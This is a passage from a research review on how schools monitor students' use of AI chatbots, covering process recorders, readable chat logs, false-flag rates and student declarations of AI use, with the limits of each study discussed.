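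Two students, whom the paper calls Mary and Sam, both began asking better questions, but only Mary's grade improved. She stopped pasting errors and started asking about general methods, and her grade rose from 7.30 to 8.65. At first, 58% of Sam's requests were executive. Later, 64% were instrumental, but his grade fell from 5.50 to 4.37. Valle Torre and colleagues think that gaps in basic knowledge can outweigh the benefit of better questions.

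The study tested outside monitoring as much as self-monitoring, because students reviewed their messages with an adult who had read them. The total number of messages also fell, and students may have moved some of their executive requests to ChatGPT. The final exam, taken without the chatbot, is a better measure of learning, but with 18 students it could detect only a large improvement.

The researchers also argue that bad habits don't correct themselves, citing 19 students at another school who had no such lesson and showed no steady improvement. Their data don't establish this. The share of executive requests in that group drifted downwards, but it fluctuated a lot and the students sent few messages in the later weeks.

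*Characterizing Students' LLM Usage Behaviors and Their Association with Learning* (2026) reports that students in one course who often did much of the work themselves when using AI scored about 10% higher on the first midterm than those who more often let it generate the content. As the course went on, most students seemed to adjust their use without explicit guidance. The midterms had the same kinds of task as the assignments, so students who had relied too heavily on AI found out quickly. An early supervised exam may therefore give students some of the feedback a dashboard would, though this evidence is correlational.

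### Personal contracts

In a personal contract, students decide in advance how they will use AI and later check whether they kept to it. *Self-Regulated Personal Contracts as a Harm Reduction Approach to Generative AI* (Padiyath, Shen and Ericson, 2026) describes a trial of these contracts in a Python course with 217 students at a large American university in autumn 2025. The course allowed students to use AI as long as they declared it.

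In week 2, students wrote their goals for the course and at least one rule for themselves, such as asking a chatbot only after being stuck for 30 minutes. They reviewed their rules in week 5, after the first midterm, and again in week 11, after the second. Nobody enforced the contracts, and students got a little credit for completing them, whatever they wrote.

Of the 185 students who completed the last review, 108 (58%) said the contract had changed how they thought about using AI. Many of these students had arrived without a settled approach. One wrote, "I'd always remember the rules I set for myself." Another 46 already had an approach, which some had chosen so they could use AI heavily, and the contract mostly just recorded it. This fits earlier research showing that "if this happens, I will do that" plans work better for starting a new habit than for changing an old one.

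Students who changed their thinking did not always change their behaviour. Twenty-three students said they forgot about the contract in the time between reviews, and 21 said they had abandoned their own rules under pressure, often because they had started an assignment too late. Students suggested weekly check-ins, examples of good and bad use, and limits built into the AI tools.

These results are all self-reported. The researchers had no comparison group and no logs of AI use, and they did not analyse whether the contracts affected midterm results. Students also answered the question about the contract's value in an assignment that their instructors would read, so some may have given favourable answers out of politeness. The 11% who admitted breaking their rules is therefore probably an undercount.

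Even a contract that students follow may not improve their grades. Padiyath and colleagues cite a controlled study by Wang and colleagues that added planning and reflection to programming lessons with ChatGPT. Students became more motivated and confident but did not learn significantly more, perhaps because managing their own study while learning to program was too much. When the guidance was minimal, they skipped the prompts to finish sooner.

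## Course studies of recorded writing and coding

The students who wrote personal contracts also judged whether they had kept to them. A process recorder gives the teacher a separate account of how a student produced an essay or program. Most research on recorders comes from single courses in which every student used one, so it can show how students reacted but not what they would have done or learned without a recorder.

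### What a recorder captures

A recorder can log keystrokes, pastes and each time a student runs a program. For essays, the record can include which websites the pasted text came from and how much the writer relied on AI grammar suggestions, according to *What is process tracking* (2024), a guide for American writing teachers by the MLA-CCCC Joint Task Force on Writing and AI.

Instructors mostly see summaries of these events. *From Idea to Classroom in Days* (Taveter and Lepp, 2026) describes a viewer for logs from Thonny, a Python editor. A teacher uploads the logs for a whole class and gets a timeline of each student's typing, pastes, errors and pauses, along with a graph of how the program grew and a replay. The viewer distinguishes text pasted from within the student's own file from text pasted from outside the editor. Without this distinction, moving a block of code within the file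 might look like copying it from a chatbot.

Teachers can use the same log to see who needs help, such as a student who keeps running a program and hitting the same error. Taveter and Lepp cite research in which feedback based on logs improved exam results, particularly for beginners. In their own pilot, run in a course with 160 participants, they collected teachers' opinions of the viewer.

*RECAP* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that records both students' edits and what they ask an AI system, which a log of edits alone doesn't show. The tool saves students' conversations with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant that works inside the editor. It also saves a hidden copy of the code whenever the student saves a file, and at least every 30 seconds during unsaved work. When Copilot proposes code, the tool compares it line by line with the student's edits over the next five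 minutes, allowing for small changes. It attributes matching edits to Copilot and most of the rest to the student. If a lot of unmatched text appears implausibly fast, the tool marks it as probably coming from another source.

The instructor sees a coloured timeline for each student, with students sorted by the share of their edits that came from AI. The instructor can open any point on a timeline to read the student's request to the AI beside the code that followed.

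He and colleagues tried RECAP in spring 2026 with 41 students on a two-week project at an American university. RECAP captured 2,034 requests to Copilot and 8,239 edits. In one replay, a student pasted the same error message into Copilot three times in 11 minutes. Each fix caused a new error, and fixing that one brought back the first. A teacher watching the replay could notice this problem, which would not be visible in the finished program, and show the student how to trace an error.

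About 44% of the requests were for explanations and 14% were for code, so He and colleagues suggest that students may use AI more to understand than to generate. That reading is generous, because about two thirds of the explanation requests were about errors, and a student who pastes in an error message may only want the error fixed.

The share of edits that came from AI fell slightly over the project (r = −0.22). This doesn't show that recording made students more independent, because there was no unrecorded group and the last days of a project may involve more small corrections. Twelve of the 41 students produced no chat records, which He and colleagues attribute to students using AI tools outside Copilot's chat.

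### Recording and plagiarism

*Plagiarism Deterrence in CS1 Through Keystroke Data* (Hart, Mano and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct evidence that recording deters cheating. Over two terms of an introductory programming course, students used an editor add-on called ShowYourWork to submit keystroke logs with their code. Students were less likely to plagiarise when they had to submit the log. The study covers only two terms of one course, and classes and assignments differ in many other ways, so it gives limited support for a general claim.

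The study came out in March 2023, so its data probably predate ChatGPT. The finding may still apply to AI use better than most older plagiarism research does, because a keystroke log, unlike a similarity checker, can reveal code copied from a chatbot as well as from a classmate. In both cases, the student enters the code without the usual false starts.

Most of the students surveyed about ShowYourWork viewed it positively, and some forgot it was there, as Tran and colleagues summarise the results. A small share found it invasive, and the main harm was anxiety. (A later version that gave students more control over their data barely changed how comfortable they felt.)

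Evidence beyond similarity can also make cases quicker to settle. *Towards Comprehensive Metrics for Programming Cheat Detection* (Vahid, Pang and Denzler, 2024) describes 30 cheating cases among 300 students over three terms, most based on measures other than similarity. All 30 students admitted cheating, and each case took one or two hours of staff time, compared with more than five in the Georgia Tech course. The admissions suggest that the instructors chose their cases well. But the method directs instructors to the most blatant cheating, so the admissions are weak evidence of how well it would work on borderline cases.

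### The Provena course

Tran and colleagues studied Provena, a recorder that was compulsory in a course that banned AI on programming assignments. Most of the 158 students were studying engineering and had to take the course for their degree. A tenth of each homework grade depended on whether Provena had logged the work. The instructors meant this to catch technical failures, but some students thought it required a minimum number of keystrokes.

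The two instructors did not use the recordings to accuse anyone, because nobody had yet evaluated how accurately Provena detected cheating. Only one of them told students this.

Near the end of the spring 2026 term, Tran and colleagues ran an anonymous survey and analysed 73 responses, from 46% of the class.

| What students were asked about | Agreed |
| --- | --- |
| Understanding why the instructor used Provena | 66% |
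| Understanding what data it collected | 56% |
| Trusting the instructor to use the data fairly | 78% |
| Provena deterring their own unauthorised help | 51% |
| Provena deterring other students' unauthorised help | 37% |
| Provena making grading fairer | 67% |
| Worry that it would misread their normal habits | 50% |
| Pressure from being recorded | 22% |
| Often thinking about being monitored | 18% |
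| Less willingness to experiment or make mistakes | 14% |

Overall, 70% would be happy to keep using Provena if it had no bugs. One student was "sick and tired" of getting the same grade as people who finished their homework in ten minutes with AI, and thought Provena made things fairer. If honest students feel their effort counts again, recording could help keep them honest, which is the opposite of crowding out.

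The 51% can't be read as the share of would-be cheats who stopped, because students who would never have used AI had nothing to be deterred from and could reasonably have answered either way. And 60% still believed that their classmates used unauthorised help at least somewhat frequently, which may well have been right. In an earlier study of logs from the same course, Price, Titus and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Copy-Paste*) found that even with Provena recording, some students submitted work that instructors considered highly suspicious.

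Tran and colleagues suggest that students may need to see some enforcement before they believe anyone is stopping cheats. This is consistent with the results of the trials of notices about caught cheating.

The 14% who became less willing to experiment were about ten people. Fewer than half of the class answered the survey, and students who disliked Provena may have been less inclined to respond. Provena's designer was one of the researchers and advised on the analysis, but did not sort the students' written answers.

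### Reacting to what they thought it did

Before Provena was explained to them, students described in the survey what they thought it did. Some thought it checked for pasted code, others that it counted keystrokes, and a few knew it kept a history of their typing. Their reactions were more closely related to these beliefs than to what the software actually did.

One student felt no pressure from Provena because they "thought it just counted keystrokes". Another worried that it might flag code that worked on the first try, which it doesn't do. Students who thought it only looked for pastes expected cheats to get round it easily. They underestimated it, since typed-in answers can also leave traces. But even a capable recorder may deter very little cheating if students think it is crude.

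If instructors explained their recorders better, students who were afraid to make a mess would probably benefit, but some others might become more self-conscious. They were relaxed only because they didn't know that anyone could replay their work. The low figures for pressure therefore partly reflect ignorance, and a class that fully understood the tool could report more pressure or less.

A detailed explanation might also teach determined students how to avoid detection. Tran and colleagues recommend telling students what the tool records and that it is meant to capture messy work, but keeping the specific warning signs private. Other instructors have shown students more. In *Impact of Several Low-Effort Cheating-Reduction Methods in a CS1 Class*, Vahid, Downey and colleagues (2023) tried six methods, including a classroom demonstration of the instructor's tools. Students saw a similarity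 checker, statistics on time spent and the access instructors had to each student's full coding history.

The two instructors of the Provena course described the tool in different levels of detail. Comparing their students could have tested whether explanation helps, but the survey did not ask which lectures students attended. A single survey also cannot show that students' beliefs about the software caused their reactions, because a student who already distrusted the instructor might have assumed the worst about it.

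### Essay recorders

Teachers have turned to essay recorders partly because AI detectors make mistakes. Companies that sell detectors admit that their tools misidentify human writing as AI around 4% of the time, according to EdSurge's *Should Instructors Ask Students to Show Document Histories* (2024). A document's history can show whether a large block of text was added all at once. But a growing number of writing teachers object that checking this history is surveillance and violates students' privacy.

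Much of the research on how essay recorders affect students comes from the companies that make the recorders. One recorder, Grammarly Authorship, labels each passage of a document as typed, copied from an AI tool or taken from another source. According to Grammarly's guide for instructors, students see the same report as their teachers.

*Gain Insight Into Student Writing in the AI Era* (Caloiaro and Lilienthal, 2025) describes a pilot in two writing courses at the University of Florida. Caloiaro teaches there and Lilienthal works for Grammarly. The syllabus included a privacy notice, and students got no points for using Grammarly's Authorship tool. About 40% used it for at least one piece of writing. Caloiaro and Lilienthal say that writing improved over time, but the trend they report is that students acted on more of Grammarly's suggestions each week. That measures how much students used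 Grammarly, which could have increased without their learning to write better. The next step was to make the tool compulsory and see whether students wrote differently.

Grammarly's *A University of Florida Professor Stopped Fighting AI in His Classroom* (2026) describes a peer-reviewed study by Brian Harfe and Aaron Thomas of 310 essays from another University of Florida course. Students started with an AI-generated draft, revised it as much as they liked and handed in the Authorship report with the essay. They had written permission to leave the draft unchanged, but only two did. On average, students kept about 76% of the draft.

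Grammarly credits the assignment's design for this engagement. The recording may also have contributed, because students knew Harfe could replay every edit. They also had to write a reflection explaining their choices. A group with the same assignment but no recorder would have shown how much each mattered.

The largest of the three surveys, Revision History's *Research Pilot* (2026), covers 349 students and 13 teachers in a Wisconsin school district before and after eight weeks with the company's software. The software recorded students' writing, the websites they visited and their AI use. An education professor at the University of Delaware did the analysis, with funding from Tabwrite.

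Teachers' confidence that students had written their own work rose from 2.62 to 3.54 on a five-point scale. Students worried slightly less about false accusations of AI use and felt slightly more comfortable sharing rough drafts (3.51 to 3.74). The greater comfort with sharing drafts is some evidence against a chilling effect, since students who feared judgement of their unfinished work should have become less willing to show it.

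But the software also offered an AI coach, which may have made students more comfortable whether or not anyone watched them write. Heavy users reported the biggest gains, perhaps because students who liked writing used the software more. The teachers' answers measure confidence, which can rise even if students do no more of the work themselves.

Universities are also testing Turnitin Clarity, a writing space that shows instructors each student's draft history, writing time and pasted text. In UCLA's *Turnitin Clarity* pilot, students could also see the record of their writing and AI use. San José State University's *Turnitin Clarity* pilot surveyed participants in the middle and at the end of the spring 2026 term. The University of Queensland is running its trial in the second half of 2026 and will use the results to decide whether to extend it, according to the university's *Turnitin Clarity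 Pilot*.

Nearly a third of the requests to Clarity's AI assistant were for a review or other general feedback, according to Turnitin's own figures, reported by IT Brief UK. This could mean students ask better questions when a teacher may see them, but Turnitin also says the assistant refuses to write the assignment, so students who wanted finished text had good reason to go elsewhere.

### How replays change grades

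Recording can affect students even if it doesn't change how they work, because it changes what the teacher sees. In *Understanding How Students use ChatGPT in Writing and How Instructors Perceive it* (2026), a Virginia Tech dissertation, 50 instructors graded six essays, first from the text alone and then after watching replays of the writing. The median grade fell from B to C+. Grades fell on every part of the marking scheme, and the biggest drops were for essays whose writers had left most of the work to AI.

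The text was the same both times, so the instructors were grading something besides the text. Grading this way is defensible if the essay is supposed to show what the student can do. It is harder to defend in a course that allows AI, where a student could follow every rule and still lose marks because the replay made a poor impression. Instructors who plan to grade the process should say so before students start writing.

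### How many flags are wrong

Many recorders also raise warnings, and even a fairly accurate tool will flag some honest students. Suppose 40 students in a class of 200 break the rule on AI. A tool that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 160 would flag 32 students who broke the rule and 8 who didn't. One in five of the 40 flagged students would have done nothing wrong, and the tool would miss 8 students who broke the rule.

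These error rates are invented. With the same rates, the share of wrong flags depends on how many students break the rule.

| Rule-breakers in a class of 200 | Rule-breakers flagged | Honest students flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 32 | 8 | 20% |
| 20 | 16 | 9 | 36% |
| 10 | 8 | 9.5 | 54% |

A recorder that deters cheating makes its own flags less reliable. If it reduced the number of rule-breakers from 40 to 10, more than half of the remaining flags would be wrong, even though the software worked as well as before. An instructor who had learned to trust the flags in the first term would then accuse mostly innocent students.

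Wrong flags also add up over a term. If an honest student has a 5% chance of a flag on each of ten assignments, and each flag is independent of the others, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

About 64 of the 160 honest students would get a flag at some point. In practice, the same students would probably get flags repeatedly, because an unusual way of working looks unusual every week. Fewer honest students would then get a flag, but some would get five or six. An instructor might take six flags as overwhelming evidence even though all six came from one harmless habit.

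Some monitoring tools have already made honest work look suspicious, and others easily could. In *Trying out Grammarly Authorship Beta*, Mills found that an early version labelled dictated text as copied and pasted, which would be especially unfair to students who dictate because of a disability. A plagiarism check added to ShowYourWork flagged nearly every file because students had pasted in the starter code for their assignments. He et al. warn that RECAP may mistake a large block of code typed by hand for outside help. Codio, a coding platform for courses, treats unusually few deletions as a sign of possible plagiarism, but a student who works out a program on paper first would also delete very little.

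Comparing students with their own earlier work only partly solves the problem. *Stability and Contextual Sensitivity of Keystroke Process Features* cautions that changes in how a student writes may come from a new task or genre. A student who drafts stories quickly might write a lab report slowly and in fragments, and software that compares the two rhythms could wrongly flag the report as someone else's work.

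Designers can prevent some predictable false flags. The writing tool described in Class Companion's *How is pasted text calculated?* doesn't flag students for pasting the question, the source text or their own earlier answers. Tran and colleagues advise instructors to treat other flags as a reason to talk with the student. A replay helps in that conversation because the student can point to the moment in question and explain it.

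### Recording as proof of honest work

Some students want a record to protect themselves. One in the Provena course wrote, "if I ever got accused of cheating I could prove I didn't". A student in the Florida pilot valued Authorship because "the way I write is similar to language used by GPTs". A recorder gives such students a defence they lack when a detector produces a score that nobody can explain.

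Davalos and Zhang propose a timeline of a student's work that both the student and the teacher can consult. It is meant to make the learning process visible, guide feedback and discourage misuse. People would make every judgement about misconduct. Davalos and Zhang have not tested the idea in a trial.

A record of a student's writing or coding is good evidence of long work on an assignment, including mistakes and corrections. It is weaker evidence of who did the thinking, because a student can type out ideas or code that came from somewhere else. AI agents that can operate a computer may also make it easier to fake a convincing record.

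Honest students can also lack records of their work. Provena sometimes failed to upload its logs, and a student who wrote a first draft by hand has no keystroke record of it. Once a school expects proof, a missing record can look like evidence of cheating.

This can happen even when recording is voluntary. Suppose none of the 40 rule-breakers in the same class of 200 shares a record. If 40% of the honest students share theirs, 136 students have no record and 29% of those broke the rule, so a missing record means little. If 90% of the honest students share, only 56 students have no record and 71% of those broke the rule. The other 16 may have withheld their records for privacy or lost them to a software fault, but their teacher would have a statistical reason to suspect them.

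## Chat records and students' willingness to ask for help

A chat record shows how a student produced an answer, as a keystroke log does, but it also shows what the student didn't understand. This makes it more useful to a teacher and potentially more embarrassing for the student. If students ask different questions when a teacher can read them, the teacher will learn less from the chats than expected, and some students will go without help.

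No trial appears to have told a randomly chosen group of students that their teacher can read their AI chats, then measured their willingness to ask for help. The nearest recent experiment, in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), varied whether computer science students thought their tutor was a human or an AI, but did not vary whether a teacher could read the conversation. The most direct evidence on how visibility affects asking for help is decades old.

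### Experiments on private help

In *Effects of Computer Privacy on Help-Seeking* (1988), Karabenick and Knapp had students choose between help from a person and automated help from a computer. According to Moore, Sanders and Looby in *Can We Chat Privately?* (2023), Karabenick and Knapp found that the privacy of a computer could increase help-seeking when students were likely to fail. Karabenick and Knapp suggested that students who preferred the computer wanted to avoid embarrassment in front of another person. They also recommended surveying students and workers about privacy and monitoring on shared computer systems, where other people might see their requests.

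In another study that year, the same researchers found that the students who struggled most were less likely to seek help than those who struggled moderately. They thought embarrassment was part of the reason. If so, letting teachers read chats may do the most harm to the students in greatest need of help.

A computer differs from a person in more than privacy, though. Students may prefer it because it is quicker or never gets impatient. To separate out privacy, Shapiro (1978), in *Help Seeking*, kept the source of help the same and changed only what was public. Participants judged how neurotic other people were, and Shapiro told them, falsely, that they were doing badly. They could consult a set of guidelines for help. Shapiro separately varied whether their performance was public and whether their use of the guidelines was public.

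In Shapiro's study, participants were most likely to seek help when their performance was public but asking for help was private. A student who uses a private chatbot for graded homework is in much the same position, because the teacher sees the grade but not the questions. Giving the teacher the transcripts makes both public, so Shapiro's result suggests that students would ask for less help.

That prediction is uncertain because a teacher is a different kind of observer. Some students may be glad that a teacher can see where they are stuck, while others may worry that their questions will affect their grades. Shapiro's participants also had only one source of help, whereas a student with a phone can open another chatbot.

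### What students say about being watched

Moore and colleagues analysed a survey of 532 students at a large public university in the American South about their library's live chat service. Students who were more anxious about looking for information were more interested in using the chat, but also more worried about its privacy.

In a survey about a library chat service, each extra point of anxiety on a five-point scale raised the odds of a student reporting a stronger intention to use it by 51%. Each extra point of privacy concern lowered those odds by 29%. The 51% figure compares students with the same level of privacy concern. Without that adjustment it falls to 32%, because privacy worries put off some of the anxious students whom the service would otherwise attract. On these estimates, about 1.2 more points of privacy concern would cancel the added interest from one more point of anxiety.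 But the survey measured intentions at a single time, and the chat was with library staff, not an AI system.

Two other surveys suggest that students care about who might judge them. *A comparison of technologically mediated and face to face help* surveyed 226 students and found that those who felt more threatened by asking for help were less inclined to seek it face to face, but found no such pattern for help through technology. *The Effects of Generative AI on Computing Students' Help-Seeking Preferences* (2024) reports that computing students were more comfortable asking ChatGPT than asking an instructor or asking in public. But they were most comfortable asking other students, so they did not simply want to hide their questions from everyone. A chatbot could therefore lose much of its appeal if teachers see the chats, even if classmates never do.

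Students have also said that they behave differently online when they think staff are watching. Dawson (2006), in *The impact of institutional surveillance technologies on student behaviour*, surveyed on-campus and distance students, who said that thinking the institution and its teachers were monitoring them influenced what they browsed, which topics they discussed and how they wrote in discussion forums.

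These findings are based on reported rather than observed behaviour, and some of the changes may be harmless. A student who takes more care over a forum post may write a better one. But with a tutor, a clumsy question such as "I don't get any of this" can be the most useful one to ask. Students may also have more to hold back in a chat that would otherwise be private than in forum posts, which classmates could read anyway.

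### What logged conversations show

Researchers have collected many real conversations between students and AI systems, but the students had agreed to take part in research. Abdelghani and colleagues collected 808 messages from German pupils using a mathematics tutor. *The StudyChat Dataset* (McNichols, Ikram and Lan, 2026) contains 16,851 messages recorded over two semesters of an AI course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) compares 500 conversations from several university courses, including 100 from StudyChat.

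| Study | What students knew or had agreed to |
| --- | --- |
| Abdelghani and colleagues | Pupils and their guardians consented in writing to a study in which the app monitored messages in real time |
| McNichols and colleagues | Students knew about the recording, and staff told them that how they used the chatbot would not affect their grades |
| Kobler and colleagues | Students consented to research use, including analysis of their conversations |

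None of these studies compared chats that teachers could read with chats that they couldn't. Abdelghani and colleagues also do not report whether the pupils thought their teachers would see the messages. A 14-year-old might have cared more about a teacher seeing them than about a researcher seeing them.

On average, 75% of a German pupil's requests were instrumental and 25% were executive. These figures may make pupils' private habits look better than they are. The pupils used the tutor during a school lesson, and the app guarded against off-task messages, whereas a pupil doing homework alone late at night has more reason to ask for the answer. The pupils also had to send at least six valid messages before they could finish, and half of them sent seven or fewer, so they may have asked some questions only to reach the minimum.

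StudyChat came closer to ordinary use because its chatbot worked like ChatGPT and students could use it on assignments without restrictions. Of the 295 students on the course, 203 agreed to share their chats. The other 92 could use the same chatbot without having their data collected, and they may have included students with more to hide. McNichols and colleagues warn that participants may have behaved differently because they knew they were being recorded.

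Kobler and colleagues classified 92% of the StudyChat conversations they sampled as answer-seeking, compared with 66.5% of 400 conversations with tutors that had teaching constraints, such as asking guiding questions. Only 2% of the StudyChat conversations were mainly exploratory, compared with 15.5% of the others. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraints, because the courses also differed, and StudyChat was part of weekly assignments while the other tools were optional.

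The 92% figure suggests that recording alone doesn't stop students from asking for answers, at least when the rules allow it and their grades aren't at risk. The share in private chats could hardly be much higher. But students might have taken their most blatant requests to another chatbot, where the researchers couldn't count them.

The results also depend heavily on how researchers classify the messages. McNichols and colleagues found that 31% of StudyChat messages were questions about concepts, more than the 26% that asked the chatbot to write something. A question about which Python command sorts a list could count as conceptual under their scheme and as answer-seeking under the one used by Kobler and colleagues. Both figures describe chats from the same course, but a teacher who sees "92% answer-seeking" could get a much worse impression of the class than one who sees "31% conceptual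 questions".

### What teachers could gain

The best argument for teacher access to chat records is that it can reveal what a class finds confusing. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tools that instructors designed for their own courses. The tools raised scores on exams taken without AI by about 0.3 standard deviations. Of the 25 instructors who used AI in their courses, four said they had used chat logs to identify students' difficulties, or as one put it, to "see where people are getting tripped up".

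The trial didn't test whether reading the logs helped. The tools also provided practice questions, simulations and coaching, and the trial was too small to separate their effects. But chat logs may replace information that teachers used to get in person. Six of the instructors noticed changes in how students used human help, and one reported fewer emails and office-hour visits.

Over-reliance is harder to spot. In the autumn StudyChat class, students who often asked the chatbot to write English as well as code averaged 84% on exams, compared with about 89% for students who mostly asked coding questions. But grouping students this way didn't significantly improve predictions of their results, so teachers should not treat a chat pattern as proof that a student is learning little.

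Frequent messages are an even poorer warning sign that a student is struggling. On the first spring exam, the tenth of StudyChat students who sent the most messages averaged 88%, while the tenth who sent the fewest averaged 78%. The difference was borderline statistically significant, and it doesn't show that asking more questions raised scores.

The chatbot's design also affects how many messages students send. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 132 students on an introductory programming course to one of four AI assistants. Students whose assistant answered only with questions and could not see their code sent an average of 11 messages per problem, compared with 4 or 5 in the other groups. Many of the extra messages may have been students explaining their problem or trying to get a useful reply.

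There is less evidence that teachers would spot distress. Only 1.5% of StudyChat messages were off topic, a category that includes small talk, greetings and thanks. Students may have kept personal matters out of the chat because they knew it was being recorded, or they may have had little reason to raise them in a coursework tool. A teacher who reads transcripts once a week could also find an urgent message too late, which automatic safety alerts are meant to prevent.

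### Moving to private chatbots

Students already leave school chatbots for reasons other than privacy. In the trial by Eastwood and colleagues, 20 of the 132 students (15%) said they had also used another chatbot, despite instructions to use the assigned one. Seventeen complained that the assigned chatbot gave inadequate guidance, and some also said it went in circles or forgot the context. None of the reasons the researchers identified concerned monitoring.

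The 15% is probably too low for everyone who signed up, because the analysis left out students who never used the assigned chatbot, some of whom may have used only an outside one. The rate was highest, at 23%, among students whose assistant had access to their code but replied only with questions, though the differences between groups were not significant. A school that finds students leaving its chatbot should therefore check whether the chatbot is helpful before blaming the monitoring.

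The desire for privacy can also lead people to ask their questions elsewhere. *Avoiding Social Judgment, Seeking Privacy* (2026) describes mothers who took sensitive questions to chatbots instead of Facebook groups, where relatives and friends might read them. They could post anonymously in the groups, but the administrators would still know who they were. A school chatbot that hides students' questions from classmates but not from teachers offers similar partial privacy. The comparison is loose, because the mothers also wanted to avoid harsh comments from strangers and liked the chatbots' quick answers.

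Such moves could distort a school's records. Suppose a class sends the school's chatbot 1,000 requests a month, 400 of them for finished answers, and the school then announces that teachers can read the chats.

| What happens after the announcement | Requests for explanations in the log | Requests for answers in the log | Share asking for answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing changes | 600 | 400 | 40% |
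| Students do more of the work themselves | 600 | 200 | 25% |
| Students send 200 requests for answers to a private chatbot | 600 | 200 | 25% |
| Students do that, and embarrassed students drop 100 basic questions | 500 | 200 | 29% |

The log seems to show an improvement in every case but the first, even where some students get less help than before. A teacher would need other evidence to tell these cases apart, such as a supervised test or an anonymous survey about outside chatbots.

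Students who leave a monitored school chatbot for a general one could also end up with a worse tutor. Many school chatbots are designed to guide students without giving them the full solution, while a general chatbot will usually provide it. If monitoring drives away the students who rely most on finished answers, they may switch to a tool that provides them more readily.

A trial could measure these effects by giving every student the same chatbot and randomly assigning students to groups in which the teacher can read the full chats, only a summary or nothing. Researchers would tell each group accurately what the teacher could see, then compare the students' questions, their use of other chatbots and their scores on a supervised test. The trial would need to be larger than the one by Eastwood and colleagues. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20% in the share of students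 using other chatbots, it would need about 200 students in each group.

### Summaries instead of transcripts

Teachers rarely have time to read every transcript, so a summary could save them work and protect some privacy. *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* describes how such a system could work. A student talks to an AI tutor on the course website, and a filter removes sensitive information before the system stores the conversation. When the session ends, a second AI model sorts the student's messages into planning, tracking progress and improving a solution. It then briefly summarizes what the student wanted and found difficult, and lists possible risks, such as relying on direct answers.

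The teacher sees these reports for each named student and an overview of the class, but not the transcripts. The system's filter may remove a personal disclosure that a worried teacher would want to know about.

The designers tested the prototype with six instructors and eight students in a three-hour workshop. Participants explored 230 sessions from a 2024 programming class, with pseudonyms in place of students' names. On average, the students rated their comfort with what the system shared at 4.25 out of 5. But the workshop didn't test whether students ask different questions when a teacher receives summaries of their own chats.

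The students' comments suggest that some would be less willing to ask for help if teachers could see records of their chats. One did not want teachers to know "how many questions I asked", in case it seemed like too many, yet the prototype displays the number of messages in a session. Another wanted to keep mistaken ideas private. A third warned that using the summaries as evidence of plagiarism could turn students against teachers and make students less willing to use AI tools. Teachers could easily use the list of risks that way, even though the designers intended it to prompt them to offer help.

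Some instructors wanted more evidence than the summaries provided. One suggested an option to inspect the details for students at risk. That would help a teacher check a worrying report, but students could no longer count on their transcripts staying private. Students who asked most often for direct answers would be the most likely to lose that privacy and would have the most reason to use another chatbot.

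Teachers need some way to check the reports, because AI models can misread conversations. Kobler and colleagues found that GPT-5 was about as consistent as human raters in judging whether students were seeking answers. But on one course where students practised with past exam questions, automated methods flagged 72% of conversations as related to assignments, while human raters put the figure at only 7%. A teacher who saw only a summary might have mistaken ordinary exam practice for students getting a chatbot to do their homework. The researchers also warn that schools could use their measures to monitor students inappropriately.

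A teacher deciding what to teach again may not need reports on individual students. One instructor at the workshop asked for a list of the topics and mistakes that came up most often across the class, which would show where students were confused without revealing who had asked. Another suggested letting students choose how much to show their teachers, so that a student who wanted help could share a full conversation while others kept theirs private.

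## Studies of students' own declarations of AI use

A declaration can cover the private chatbots that a school's chat records miss, but the teacher usually can't check whether it is true.

Universities often rely on students to declare their AI use. Ansari (2026), in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, classified 55 policy documents on AI and assessment, nearly half of them British. Seventeen relied mainly on students disclosing their AI use, and only two on detecting and punishing it. In a survey of students reported in *Exploring Student Perception on Gen AI Adoption in Higher Education* (2026), 46% thought declarations should be compulsory, 19% disagreed and the rest were neutral.

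### Blank forms at King's Business School

King's Business School in London required students to complete a declaration of AI use on their coursework coversheet. According to Micallef and Petrovska's *Structuring Transparency* (2026), Chahna Gonsalves (2024) found that 74% did not complete it. In interviews, students said they feared academic consequences, found the guidelines ambiguous and saw staff enforce them inconsistently. Other students also influenced them. Some felt that completing the declaration was like admitting to plagiarism.

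The 74% is the share of students who left the declaration blank, which can include students who did not use AI. Suppose 100 students hand in coursework, 74 of them leave the declaration blank, and 30 of the 100 used AI. If all 26 completed forms came from AI users, only 4 students left their AI use undeclared. If none of the completed forms came from AI users, all 30 did. If 80 students had used AI, the number would be between 54 and 74. A teacher can therefore learn little from a blank form without already knowing how many students used AI, which the form was supposed to show.

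Loughborough University similarly notes that students may misunderstand or forget the rules as well as deliberately conceal what they did. Ansari also cites a small law-faculty survey in which a similar share, 71% of 94 respondents, did not declare their AI use. Even with a random sample, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points either way.

A form can remove some of the ambiguity by requiring every student to answer. The University of Southampton's *Why and how to construct an AI declaration* recommends a statement that the student either has or has not used AI. A blank then means only that the form is incomplete, and a student who wants to hide AI use has to lie. Some students may be unwilling to lie, although honesty pledges before exams have mostly failed to reduce cheating.

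### A form for every use

Garcia Ramos (2025), in *Development and introduction of a document disclosing AI-use*, describes a more demanding system in two courses she taught at Louisiana State University. Students had to fill in a form each time they used AI, giving the task, the tool, their exact prompts, the percentage of AI use and their reasons. Anyone found to have used AI without reporting it got zero for the assignment. Sixty of the 238 chemistry students and 3 of the 16 students on an honours course submitted forms, and 34 of these 63 students agreed to take part in the study.

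About 56% said they had used AI for more than three quarters of the task, and many of the heavy users said they had run out of time. So at least some students will admit to heavy use, but the study can't show whether they did so because they trusted the instructor or feared a zero.

The details students gave were less reliable. When asked for their exact prompts, some wrote answers such as "Every question". One honours student pasted every question on a worksheet into an AI tool but reported using AI for 30% of it. The forms also provide no information about the 178 chemistry students who never filed one. Garcia Ramos suggests that explaining each use could help students regulate their own study, but she did not test this.

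Declarations can also give little detail when AI use is allowed. Maguire et al. (2025), in *Themes in the declared use of generative artificial intelligence*, studied an assessment in which students could use AI if they declared and explained it. According to Micallef and Petrovska, many students described superficial uses such as proofreading, and few explained how AI had shaped their reasoning. They may have used AI only in these ways, or they may have left out other uses.

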